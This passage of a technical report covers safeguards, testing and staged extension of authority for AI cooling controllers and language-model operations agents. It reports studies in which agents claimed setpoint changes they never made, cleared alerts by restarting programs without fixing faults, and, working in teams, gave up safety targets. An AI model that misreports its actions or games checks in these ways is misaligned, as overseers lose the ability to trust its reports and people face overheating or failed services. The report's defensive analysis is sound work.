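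The researchers used a small test room with 22 servers to compare methods that were too risky to test in the data centre. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a temperature limit of 22°C. Two other reinforcement-learning methods saved energy but exceeded the limit, whereas the researchers' own method never exceeded it. A buyer should therefore ask for the temperature record behind any claim about energy savings.

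Field trials like this are rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up as the algorithms have grown more sophisticated.

### Simulations and vendors' claims

A controller can become outdated when the operator adds servers or agrees a new temperature limit with a customer. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward and a second neural network to produce a new controller for each change without retraining. In simulations, the average violation of the temperature limit was below 0.2°C with these controllers, compared with 0.77°C to 8.78°C with the alternatives. In a simulated 40-day run with two changes, controllers that needed several days of retraining broke the limit by up to 4°C.

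An average violation can hide dangerous peaks. A room that is 4°C too hot for 72 minutes a day and within its limits the rest of the time has an average violation of 0.2°C. The method also interpolates between the situations it trained on, so a room denser than any in its training data would need new training and tests.

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen-Perez et al., 2025) presents a simulator of the Frontier supercomputer's liquid cooling system. The best controller kept temperatures within the target range 95.6% of the time and cut the cooling towers' energy use by 13%. A version that couldn't adjust the valves for individual groups of servers kept temperatures in range only 64.9% of the time. Restricting what an AI can adjust can therefore make a plant less safe if the AI needs that control to prevent overheating.

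The best controller was trained on five cabinets but still stayed within the target range 92.6% of the time on a simulated system of 25. Even 95.6% leaves about an hour a day outside that range. This may be harmless, because a target range is usually narrower than the range equipment can survive, but the percentage doesn't show how hot the servers became.

Some headline figures measure money rather than energy. *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%*, from Tomorrow's World Today, describes a Penn State University simulation of a data centre in Houston. The software accounts for electricity prices as well as the weather, so savings would depend on how much local prices vary.

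Phaidra (2026), a company led by Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 account, claims that its AI reduced temperature overshoots during sudden increases in load by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers in live data centres. Phaidra says the conventional controllers' response is delayed by three to five minutes because they respond only after the coolant warms, while its AI monitors the servers' power use and responds in under ten seconds.

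The claim is plausible, because power use rises before the coolant warms. But the AI had an earlier warning than the conventional controllers, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from learning. A simple rule that increases cooling when power use rises might achieve much of the same benefit. Overshoot measures temperature control, so the figure doesn't directly measure energy use.

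Buyers should ask how the learned controller compares with a good conventional optimiser, as well as with the existing rules. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that classical gradient-based optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts settings in the direction that improves the result, is largely missing from research on data centre cooling. This method gives the same answer for the same inputs, and engineers can follow its calculations. If it achieves most of the learned controller's savings, an operator may reasonably decide that the learned controller isn't worth the extra safeguards.

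## Checking the actions of language-model agents

The software around a language-model agent has to decide whether to allow each command, and then check whether the command worked. A safety filter can lower a proposed water temperature from 24°C to 20.5°C, but it can't make a similar adjustment to a command to delete a database.

The payment program from the start of this report has a new release, number 42, that never clears its memory. The release goes live at 13:30, and at 14:00 an alarm warns that payments are slow. An agent investigates and proposes a return to release 41. These times and numbers are illustrative. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, describes a similar incident. The agent there looks up recent changes, runs a few queries to distinguish the possible causes, and proposes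 a fix. The fix must pass several checks before it reaches all customers.

### Evidence, permissions and the form of the command

The agent should give the source of each piece of evidence and the time it read that source, so that other software can check the claim. For example, it might state that release 42 started at 13:30, according to the deployment log as read at 14:03. The time is needed because the facts may change while the agent works, as they did for the automation in the AWS outage of October 2025. If an engineer installs release 43 at 14:05, a proposal based on the earlier reading is out of date.

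Good evidence also has to rule out other causes. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 simulated failures, with and without unrelated disturbances such as a brief network delay. The disturbances made every agent worse at diagnosis. The agents tended to blame the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the anomaly they were pursuing. In the payment example, rising memory use is weak evidence that release 42 is at fault if busy servers always use more memory. It is much stronger evidence if memory is rising only on the servers that run release 42.

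The agent can do all this with read-only access. To make the change, it needs a credential that covers only the payment program, allows only a return to an earlier release and expires after perhaps 15 minutes. A narrow credential would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The time limit protects against an agent that finds the credential weeks later and uses it for something else.

The agent should use a typed action instead of writing the command itself. It fills in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary software turns the form into a command.

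| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Return to an earlier release |
| Program | Payments |
| Release now running | 42 |
| Release to restore | 41 |
| Where | One region |
| First stage | 5% of traffic |
| Valid until | 14:20 |

Checking the seven fields of a typed action is much easier than judging any command an agent might invent. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs cloud services by writing Kubernetes commands. The system rejects any command that chains several together or opens an interactive session, because nobody could verify every possible combination. Without these restrictions, 10.5% of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have made the system hang. Typed actions are stricter still, because the agent can request only what a form's fields allow. But engineers must design a form for each kind of repair, and the agent can't carry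 out an unusual fix even when it would be the right one.

### The gate, the trial run and the first customers

The completed form goes to a gate, a program outside the model that applies fixed rules and that the agent can't bypass. For the payment program, the gate might require that:

- release 42 is still running at this moment;
- release 41 ran for at least a week without a serious fault;
- release 42 did not change the format of stored data, which release 41 might be unable to read;
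- no engineer or other agent has changed the program in the past ten minutes;
- the agent has not already attempted a repair in the past hour.

If any rule fails, the gate blocks the change and alerts an engineer. It also requires a person's approval if the form covers every region. Unlike a language model, the gate always returns the same result for the same inputs.

The next check is a trial run, such as the Kubernetes "dry run", which processes a command and shows the result without applying it. This catches a misspelt name or an invalid setting, but it can't show whether release 41 will cope with today's traffic. A realistic test copy of the service could show more, if the operator has one.

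The change then reaches a small share of real customers, which engineers call a canary release. Suppose release 41 has a fault of its own that makes 2% of payments fail. The chance of seeing no failures in n payments is

0.98ⁿ

which falls to 5% after about 150 payments. If the trial handles one payment a second, it needs two and a half minutes. To detect a fault that affects one payment in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 50 minutes, during which most customers would still be using the broken release. A short trial also misses slow faults. Release 42 took half an hour to cause trouble, so it would have passed a ten-minute trial easily.

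### Why a second check needs its own evidence

A gate adds little protection if it relies on the same faulty data as the agent. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested this on a simulated power grid with many solar installations. An operator received requests to let some installations export more power, which is unsafe if it pushes the voltage too high. A gate decided on each request by using a physical model of the grid to predict the voltage.

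The gate approved 3% of unsafe requests when the data it shared with the agent were accurate, and 95% when they were false. A gate that also used independent meter readings approved 3.1% of unsafe requests when the shared data were false, but 20% when the false data were designed to defeat it.

A larger safety margin was a poor substitute for independent readings. A margin of 0.5% let through 71% of unsafe requests and rejected about half of the safe ones. A margin of 1% let through 22% of unsafe requests and rejected every safe one. The gate that used independent readings rejected 22% of safe requests. These were all within 1% of the limit, and an operator would see fewer refusals on an ordinary day.

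A simple calculation shows why sharing data is so damaging. Let s be the share of harmful requests for which the common data hide the danger, and let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of the remaining harmful requests that each check misses. If those misses are independent, then

share that passes both = s + (1 − s) × m₁ × m₂

If two checks each miss 5% of harmful requests and share no faulty data, 0.25% of harmful requests pass both. If shared data hide the danger in 2% of cases, about 2.2% pass both, nine times as many. Even a perfect second check that used the same data would only reduce this to 2%.

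A gate can also be less independent than it looks. In another of Xia's tests, the grid's records listed some equipment on the wrong electrical phase, an ordinary clerical error. The independent gate still approved 12% of unsafe requests because it used the same records to work out what each meter was measuring. An operator should therefore trace the source of each reading, including the labels and maps needed to interpret it. For the payment program, the gate could query the servers directly to find out which release they are running, since the deployment log may be wrong if an earlier installation stopped halfway.

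Agents may look for independent evidence without being told to. In Xia's trials, agents based on three Claude models consulted the independent meters in 89% to 100% of cases, but a few times they approved an unsafe request without adequate checks. Two of the models nearly always called the gate when it was available as a tool, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations further. Compulsory use reduced safe exports by at most five percentage points, which is a small loss for not having to rely on the agent to call the gate.

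### Reading success from the system

When an alarm stops, that is only weak evidence that the fault has been repaired. Chen and colleagues describe a service that was running the wrong program file. Kubernetes reported all the service's parts as healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. The agents kept working on the fault because their system also checks whether requests succeed. After the real repair, none of 120 requests failed.

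Clark and colleagues point out that an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark, ITBench, by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the fault. In the payment example, a restart would help for only about half an hour. The check on the result should therefore send trial payments, confirm that the queues have emptied and monitor memory use for at least an hour.

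The agent that makes a repair should not choose the tests that determine whether it worked. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate agent writes the health checks before any incident occurs, using an engineer's description of a healthy service. The repairing agent then can't lower the standard to declare success.

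An agent can fix a failure even when its diagnosis is wrong. In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents that had named the wrong cause still fixed the failure 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent and conditions. Some recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy, while others tried remedies until one worked. An engineer should still investigate the cause after a successful repair, because the fault may return in a form that the remedy doesn't fix.

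The need for an independent check is clearest in an experiment on real equipment. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change settings at a test plant that supplies very dry air, using a chiller, heaters and fans. Each agent had to bring either the humidity or the temperature into a target band, and could change only one setpoint. All commands went through a safety layer that checked, in order:

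1. whether the run allowed changes to that setpoint;
2. whether the value was within its permitted range;
3. whether a person had recently changed the plant;
4. whether the change respected limits on size, frequency and total movement.

The layer then wrote the value, read it back from the plant and logged the command. It also logged every refusal.

The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs. In the other two, the chamber started unusually warm after daytime experiments, so the band may have been out of reach. The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of the refused commands named a forbidden setpoint, usually the chilled-water temperature, and the other ten would have made too large a change in one step or in total. The refusals show that an agent with wider permissions would have changed other parts of the plant, but not that the agents were reckless, since they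 had to learn the limits by being refused. The live runs had no conventional controller for comparison, so they can't show whether an agent does this job better than a simple rule.

In at least four runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had never made. In the worst case, it reported five changes over a period of three hours and ten minutes in which it sent no commands. Four of those reports included values supposedly read back from the plant. The agent twice noted that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

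A supervisor who read only those messages would have believed the agent was working. In a server room that overheats within seven minutes, such a mistake could be disastrous. The operator should confirm from the safety layer's log that a command went out, from the controller that the setpoint changed, and from separate sensors that the room responded. All three checks are necessary, because a controller can hold the new setpoint while a chiller under manual control does not respond to it.

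False reports were more common with some models than others. In runs with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of factual claims had no support in the evidence available at the time. The range was 4% to 19% for a stronger closed model, which read the plant's data every time it responded. A better model would therefore reduce the problem, but even 4% is too high for the official record of events at a cooling plant.

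### Undoing a failed repair

If release 41 turns out to be worse than release 42, the operator needs to get back to where it started. Chen and colleagues built STRATUS around this requirement. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails. STRATUS scores how bad the situation is with

severity = w₁ × A + w₂ × V + w₃ × L

where A is the number of alarms, V is the number of broken service targets and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity.

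Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the severity score. If the score is the same or lower, it keeps the changes. Otherwise, it reverses them, starting with the most recent. In one example, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, a faulty program file raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the original state.

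Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression. Each attempt ends no worse than it began, so a series of attempts can't leave the system worse than it was at the start. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent can make changes at a time. STRATUS enforces this with a lock on its own agents, but an engineer or another company's tool could still interfere.
- Undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. This is realistic for Kubernetes settings, which the platform stores and can reapply, but much harder for an application's own data.
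- Each attempt has a limited number of commands, which limits how long the agent holds the lock.

The guarantee also applies only between attempts, while customers experience the peaks in severity during them. The proof assumes that nothing changes while the agents are only reading data, but the payment program gets worse by itself as its memory fills. STRATUS could undo a good repair because traffic suddenly rose, or keep a useless one because the system recovered by itself. The severity score can also fall when a repair causes a more serious problem than the ones it fixes. If an alarm counts 1 and a broken service target counts 2, a repair that clears three alarms and breaks one target lowers the severity by 1, so STRATUS keeps it.

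The rollback mechanism made a large difference on one benchmark and none on another. The table shows the share of failures that STRATUS fixed with GPT-4o.

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undoing | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

In AIOpsLab, failed repairs left the service in a state where later attempts rarely succeeded. In ITBench, STRATUS fixed eight of its nine problems by restarting programs, so there was little damage to undo. The benefit in AIOpsLab was six more repairs, which is encouraging, but 13 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

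The first plan worked in only two of the 13 problems, and more than 30% needed at least five retries. STRATUS took 13 and a half minutes on average, about three and a half times as long as the best competing agent. Repeated experiments are harmless in a benchmark, but customers could notice each one if the agent were working on a bank's live systems. An operator could let the agent make its early attempts on a test copy or a small share of traffic.

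Those results are for a model from 2024. Clark and colleagues, some of whom built STRATUS, later tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fixed 78.5% of failures, the best result in their comparison, which they attribute to its ability to undo and retry. With unrelated disturbances, the rate fell to 61.1%, and on 13 problems involving less familiar failures, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, it fell from 59.0% to 30.8%. Current models would probably do better, but an agent that fixes most failures still needs a way to recognise those it cannot fix and hand them to an engineer.

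### Actions that cannot be undone

STRATUS rejects any action that it can't reverse, or replaces it with one that it can. For example, it moves a file to a back-up volume when the agent asks to delete it. This doesn't work for actions with effects outside the system. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, sorts tasks into three groups:

- Reversible: creating a label for a software release, which the agent can remove.
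- Compensatable: sending money abroad. A second transfer can return it, but the first one still happened.
- Irreversible: paging an engineer in the middle of the night.

A repair can belong to more than one group. Returning to release 41 is reversible, but if release 42 charged some customers twice, the company also has to refund them.

In all 12 of the main test tasks in *UndoBench*, a failure occurs after a change takes effect but before the agent receives confirmation. An agent that assumes the command failed may repeat it, for example by sending a payment twice. One safeguard is to give each request a unique number so that the receiving system ignores duplicates. If the system doesn't support this, the agent should check whether the change took effect before it retries.

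The wording of an action also affects whether it is safe to repeat. If release 42 is running, repeating "restore release 41" is safe, but running "go back one release" twice would install release 40.

An agent's action can become unsafe to undo once later work depends on it. For example, if an agent adds a column to a database and the payment program starts storing refunds in it, deleting the column would restore the old structure but destroy the refund records. *DART* (2026) concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient. The software must also check whether any completed work depends on a step before undoing it.

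### The audit record

The operator needs a record from which an investigator could reconstruct the whole repair. Al-Refai and colleagues call for traceable tool use, logs that reveal tampering, numbered versions of the rules, and a clear account of who could override the system. For the payment program, the record would include:

- the alarm and each piece of evidence, with its source and time;
- the model version and the instructions it received;
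- the completed form, the credential and the result of each gate rule;
- the command sent, the response and the test results afterwards;
- any action by a person.

The gate and the tools should write the log entries, and the agent should have no permission to change them. As Joo and Kim recommend, the safety layer's log should be the record of what happened.

The record should also include refused requests. If an agent requests a forbidden setpoint 11 times, either its instructions are poor or the limit is wrong, and engineers can find out which before an incident occurs. The record should cover what an agent learns as well. Li and colleagues' system writes a reusable repair guide after each incident and stores it under version control, so engineers can see which guide influenced a later repair and correct that guide.

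### Responsibility in teams of agents

A large repair may involve several agents, and each may assume that another is checking the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents (a manager and eight programmers). One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

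Teams of agents generally gave up more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, three percentage points. Good results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore do not reliably predict how a team will behave.

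In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did discover it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two. The explanation was weaker for the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. A group chat sometimes helped. Naming one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any part of it, worked better, but results varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification given to every agent. The specification seems to have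 worked by making the agents more cautious, since it didn't make them test more.

The study tested only Claude models on writing software and consulting proposals, so it is unclear how well the results apply to agents that run a data centre. A similar failure could occur there if one agent moved a large job into a room while another raised the temperature of the room's cooling water. Each change would be within its limits, but together they could overheat the room.

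An operator could appoint one agent as safety lead to examine the combined plan, test the result and stop the other agents if necessary. The safety lead in the experiment had permission to change anything, which would defeat the purpose of narrow credentials. A lead that can only stop work and reverse changes would be safer, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not test one. The gate should also check the total effect of all pending changes, because the safety lead is a language model too and can miss the same problem as the other agents.

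## Testing a system and extending its authority

Limits, filters and gates reduce the harm a system can do, but an operator needs test results to judge whether its decisions are good enough to carry out without approval. Testing should start where mistakes are harmless and move towards the live plant in stages.

### Five stages of testing

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for AI in service operations from E0 to E4. E0 is an untested design. The other grades depend on how realistic the test was, so using a more capable model does not by itself raise the grade. The table matches the grades to five stages of testing.

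| Stage | Grade | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | E1 | How the system compares with others on known faults, including dangerous ones | How it handles faults the simulator's designers didn't think of |
| Replay of past incidents | E2 | Whether it copes with the incomplete data of real incidents | What would have happened if staff had followed its decisions |
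| Shadow mode | E3 | Whether its decisions look sensible under live conditions | How the plant would respond to them |
| Limited live trial | E3 | Whether its actions work on a small part of the operation | Whether it does better than the existing method |
| Controlled comparison | E4 | Whether outcomes improve, and with what side effects | How it performs in conditions the comparison didn't include |

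Only simulation lets operators safely test agents on large numbers of disasters, but the scores depend heavily on how success is defined. In one set of 500 tests that Zhao and colleagues cite, agents named the right service in 76.0% of cases, but found a verified path from cause to symptom in only 61.5% and the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. An operator who wants an agent to repair causes should look at the lowest figure. Agents may also recognise a benchmark's conventions and guess the answer from them.

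Replaying past incidents adds a site's real mix of faults to the test, but only the faults that staff noticed and recorded. The records also contain results only for the checks that staff ran at the time. For example, researchers tested the diagnosis system FLASH on 250 real incidents but gave it prepared tool outputs instead of live ones.

Shadow mode tests an agent's first decision fairly but its later ones less well, because the agent's proposed actions are not carried out. If the agent would have restarted a program at 14:05 and nobody did, the data it reads at 14:10 does not show the effects of a restart. Staff may be wrong whether or not the agent agrees with them, so engineers should examine a sample of agreements as well as disagreements.

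A limited live trial might cover one room, a few cooling units or 5% of a service's traffic, with automatic rollback. It counts as E4 only if the operator plans in advance to measure recovery and side effects and has something to compare them with. The cooling trials that alternated daily between an AI and a conventional controller would arguably qualify, although Zhao and colleagues did not review work on cooling.

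The operator could test an agent by assigning each eligible incident at random to the agent or to an engineer. The agent's success rate must cover all the incidents assigned to it, including those it declines. An agent that is assigned 100 incidents, attempts the 60 easiest and fixes 57 has fixed 95% of the incidents it attempted but only 57% of those it was assigned.

In such a comparison, faster recovery can usually be detected long before any change in safety. The operator would need about 2,300 incidents handled by each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful outcomes from 2% to 1%.

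### How thin the published evidence is

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems, of which 14 only advise, six only investigate and two can make changes. Twelve of the 22 have some E3 evidence, but most of it concerns the systems that only advise or investigate. Neither of the two that can make changes, Nissist and STRATUS, has E4 evidence. Nissist was tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, while STRATUS has only benchmark results.

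The only E4 result Zhao and colleagues found was for Narya, an earlier kind of system that predicts failures and acts beforehand to protect virtual machines. Its developers measured outcomes over 15 months of live operation. They could do so because Narya chooses from a small set of actions whose results are easy to measure.

The 22 systems were selected from papers available by August 2026, so they are not a random sample of what companies run. Bilal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 28 records. Thirteen of these described operational systems, and none demonstrated broad automatic control. The two reviews overlap substantially, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate samples would be.

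Cooling research has more field evidence, but not much. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* counted 28 studies of control methods. Eighteen relied on simulation or recorded data alone, and five tested their methods on physical hardware or in a production facility. The other five were analyses or measurements that did not run a controller. With so few studies, the 64% share that relied on simulation or recorded data could plausibly be from 46% to 82%. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, and each search returned at most ten papers, so the review may have missed some field trials.

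The evidence is thinnest for language models used in operating building equipment. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four let a language model act alone in a low-risk role, but none did so in a high-risk role, such as deciding the order in which equipment starts. Four studies reached the pilot stage, two of them describing the same office, and none reported sustained use.

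That review covered only English-language, peer-reviewed work in a single index up to March 2026, and one person classified the studies. Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so they probably understate what current models can do, but using a better model would not make up for the missing field trials.

Because so little evidence is published, an operator usually has to collect its own. The shortage doesn't show that the systems fail, since all these reviews count publications and companies often keep their results private.

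### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose a cooling AI makes n independent decisions without a failure. As with the canary release of the payment program, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Showing that an AI's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without a failure, or 104 days at one decision every five minutes. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the AI would make a bad decision about every 35 days, so it would still need safeguards.

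If one failure occurs and the operator changes nothing, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the trial has to run for about 165 days. But engineers normally fix the fault and test again. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) worked out how long the new test should be for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Their target was 99% confidence that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The first test meets that target if it runs for 4,602 demands without a failure.

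| Demand on which the first test fails | Clean demands needed after the fix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

An early failure suggests that the software is poor, so repeating the original test would be too lenient. Repeated testing also eventually lets bad systems through. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing the original test, so if it were retested without any fixes, it would have a 63% chance of passing within 100 attempts. The figures in the table assume that a fix does not introduce a new fault, which is optimistic for a retrained model.

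Littlewood and Wright argue that the more useful question is how likely the system is to get through a coming period without failing. If the assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance of m more clean decisions after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 104 clean days, the chance of another 104 is therefore only about 50%. A more optimistic starting assumption would need good evidence beyond the clean record, such as design reviews or results from similar systems.

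### Why 104 days is too optimistic

The 3/n rule treats each decision as an independent trial, but software failures tend to cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several reasons for this. The conditions that cause a failure may persist, one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely, or the surroundings may become steadily harsher. All three could happen to an AI that controls cooling during a heatwave.

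Decisions made five minutes apart share the same weather, sensors and equipment. In the extreme case, all 288 decisions in a day succeed or fail together, and the trial amounts to 104 observations instead of 30,000. The upper bound is about 3% of days, or roughly ten bad days a year. The right bound probably lies between this one and the one that assumes independent decisions, but a trial without failures can't show where. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

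The season matters too. In London, a 104-day trial that starts on 1 October ends in mid-January and includes no hot afternoons. The operator should set a minimum number of hot days, busy days and maintenance days, as well as a minimum number of decisions.

A rare fault may not occur during the trial, so engineers have to create it on purpose. For example, a room that loses its cooling twice a year on average has a 57% chance of not losing it in that time. To show that a takeover fails less than once in 100 attempts, engineers need about 300 tests without a failure. They can run most of these by feeding the local controller a false temperature reading and timing the valve's response.

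Stricter targets soon become impractical to demonstrate by testing. The earlier safety-integrity example allowed the controller one wrong decision in about 3,300 cooling failures, and demonstrating that would take about 10,000 tests without a wrong decision. Only a simulator could run that many, and the result would be only as good as the simulator. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it is very difficult to show extremely high reliability this way.

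An agent can also fail in ways nobody has listed. Suppose that 1,000 test sessions reveal 12 kinds of failure, five of which occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Many kinds seen only once suggest that many more remain unseen.

A developer who calculates an ordinary upper bound on the chance of a new failure every day, and stops testing at the first good result, will too often stop early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was also tighter than the Good–Turing bounds used for comparison. The bound requires test tasks that resemble future work or differ from it in known ways. It covers how often new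 failures occur but not how bad they are, so a misspelt log entry counts the same as a deleted database.

### Gradual extension at Microsoft Azure

*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes how, over about 18 months, Microsoft's cloud networking group extended an AI system's authority. The group managed more than 12 million devices and handled about 3,000 incidents a day.

| Phase | Length | Authority of the AI |
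|---|---|---|
| Standardise the existing automation rules | 3 months | None |
| Introduce recommendations | 4 months | Advise only |
| Extend authority step by step | 5 months | Act alone on a growing set of incidents |
| Widen coverage | 6 months | Act alone, from 12 kinds of incident to 47 |

The alerts were written for people to read, so the group spent three months restructuring its monitoring data before it could train the models properly. It then began with frequent, simple incidents, where mistakes had minor consequences and results accumulated quickly.

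While the system was only advising, 94% of its recommendations were accurate. That would be too low for general authority, since a 6% error rate across 3,000 incidents a day means 180 mistakes daily. But the average may combine types of incident the system handles almost perfectly with others it handles badly, so granting authority by type avoids the problem. Managers still wanted extensive demonstrations and a detailed safety analysis before they let the system act.

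In the final phase, according to Malik, the system resolved 96.6% of the incidents that qualified for automatic handling, and none of its actions caused an incident in the two most serious categories. Average resolution time fell from 10.2 hours to five minutes.

These figures come from a member of the group and compare conditions before and after the change, without a control group. The five-minute figure covers only incidents the system resolved by itself, which were probably easier than those in the earlier average. Malik also doesn't give the number of autonomous actions, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious failures. If there had been 500 actions a day for six months, or about 90,000, a record of no serious failures would put the rate below 1 in 30,000, with the same doubts about independence. The account is good evidence that extending authority gradually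 can work in a large organisation, but weaker evidence of how much it improved the service.

Malik warns of "authority creep", in which a system gradually takes on actions that its tests didn't cover. For example, an agent approved to restart network devices might gain a tool that also changes their settings. An operator can catch this by regularly comparing what each system can do with what it was tested on.

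### Raising, holding and withdrawing authority

Zhao and colleagues propose six questions to answer before a system gets more authority:

- Which parts of the service, and what period, does the evidence for each claim cover?
- Which tools can the agent call?
- Which of those calls change anything?
- How does the agent express uncertainty or decline to act?
- What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback?
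- Which stage of testing supports the authority requested?

The last question prevents the most common mistake, treating a good score at one stage as evidence of how the agent will perform at the next. Excellent replay results justify only a period in shadow mode, and good results there justify a limited live trial.

The answers need thresholds. Malik sets some for earlier steps, such as more than six months of structured data before introducing AI recommendations, but gives no numbers to meet before letting the AI act alone. An operator has to choose its own thresholds before the trial starts, or it may adjust them to fit the results. The table suggests criteria for the two main kinds of system.

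| Decision | Cooling controller | Service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | No limit broken over the required number of decisions and hot days, and every takeover test passed | Faster recovery than engineers achieve on the same kind of incident, no detectable rise in harm, and every rollback worked |
| Hold | Good results, but only in mild weather | Good results, but too few incidents of that kind |
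| Withdraw | A limit broken, a takeover test failed, or an unexplained gap between predicted and measured temperatures | A harmful change got past the gate, a false report of success, or an unusual number of rollbacks |

Each increase in the system's authority should change only one thing, such as the temperature range, the number of rooms or the kinds of action. If results then get worse, engineers will know which change to investigate. The people who approve an increase should be independent of the team that built the system, since that team has an interest in the outcome.

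Withdrawal of a system's authority should be automatic, because taking a sound cooling AI out of service for a week loses only that week's energy savings. Zhao and colleagues recommend returning a system to shadow mode when its unsupported actions increase or the monitoring data it depends on change, and keeping it there until it passes replay and limited live tests again.

Staff will soon get annoyed with a trigger that is too sensitive and disable it. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes a week and normally has to reverse 2% of them. Chance alone would produce four or more reversals in about one week in seven, but seven or more in only about one week in 200. Seven reversals in a week is therefore a sensible trigger when the changes did no harm, but a single harmful change should be enough.

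### Retesting after an update

A new version of a model is statistically a new system, so its count of clean decisions starts at zero. If each version needs 104 days of testing and the supplier replaces it every two months, no version will complete its testing. Neubauer and colleagues note that providers sometimes update cloud models without telling customers, so an operator should insist on a fixed version and notice of any replacement.

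Replay can shorten the retest of a new version. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 recorded situations, which takes only computing time, and then examine the cases where the decisions differ. If there are 200 such cases, an engineer can review them all in a few days. The new version then runs in shadow mode for a period that includes some rehearsed faults, and regains authority in steps.

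Testing a new version only against past records is a shortcut, because even small differences in its decisions can lead the plant into situations that the records don't contain. The shortcut is reasonable for a minor update if the model has strong safeguards around it. A version that has a different design, or that often disagrees with the recorded decisions, should go through the full testing sequence.

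The same applies to changes outside the model, because new instructions, tools, sensors or repair guides can alter an agent's behaviour. The operator should record the version of each with the test results, and add every real failure to the tests that the next version must pass.

### Joining claims to evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has a main claim, which is divided into smaller claims, each with supporting evidence. It also lists defeaters, which are possibilities that would undermine a claim if true. The evidence can include logs and monitoring from live operation (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*,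 2026), so the case can be expanded as the system is given more authority.

For the example room, the main claim might be that the AI will cause overheating at most once in nine years. Four smaller claims could support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot set the water above 20°C | The building control system rejected every forbidden value in a test | A technician has bypassed the cap |
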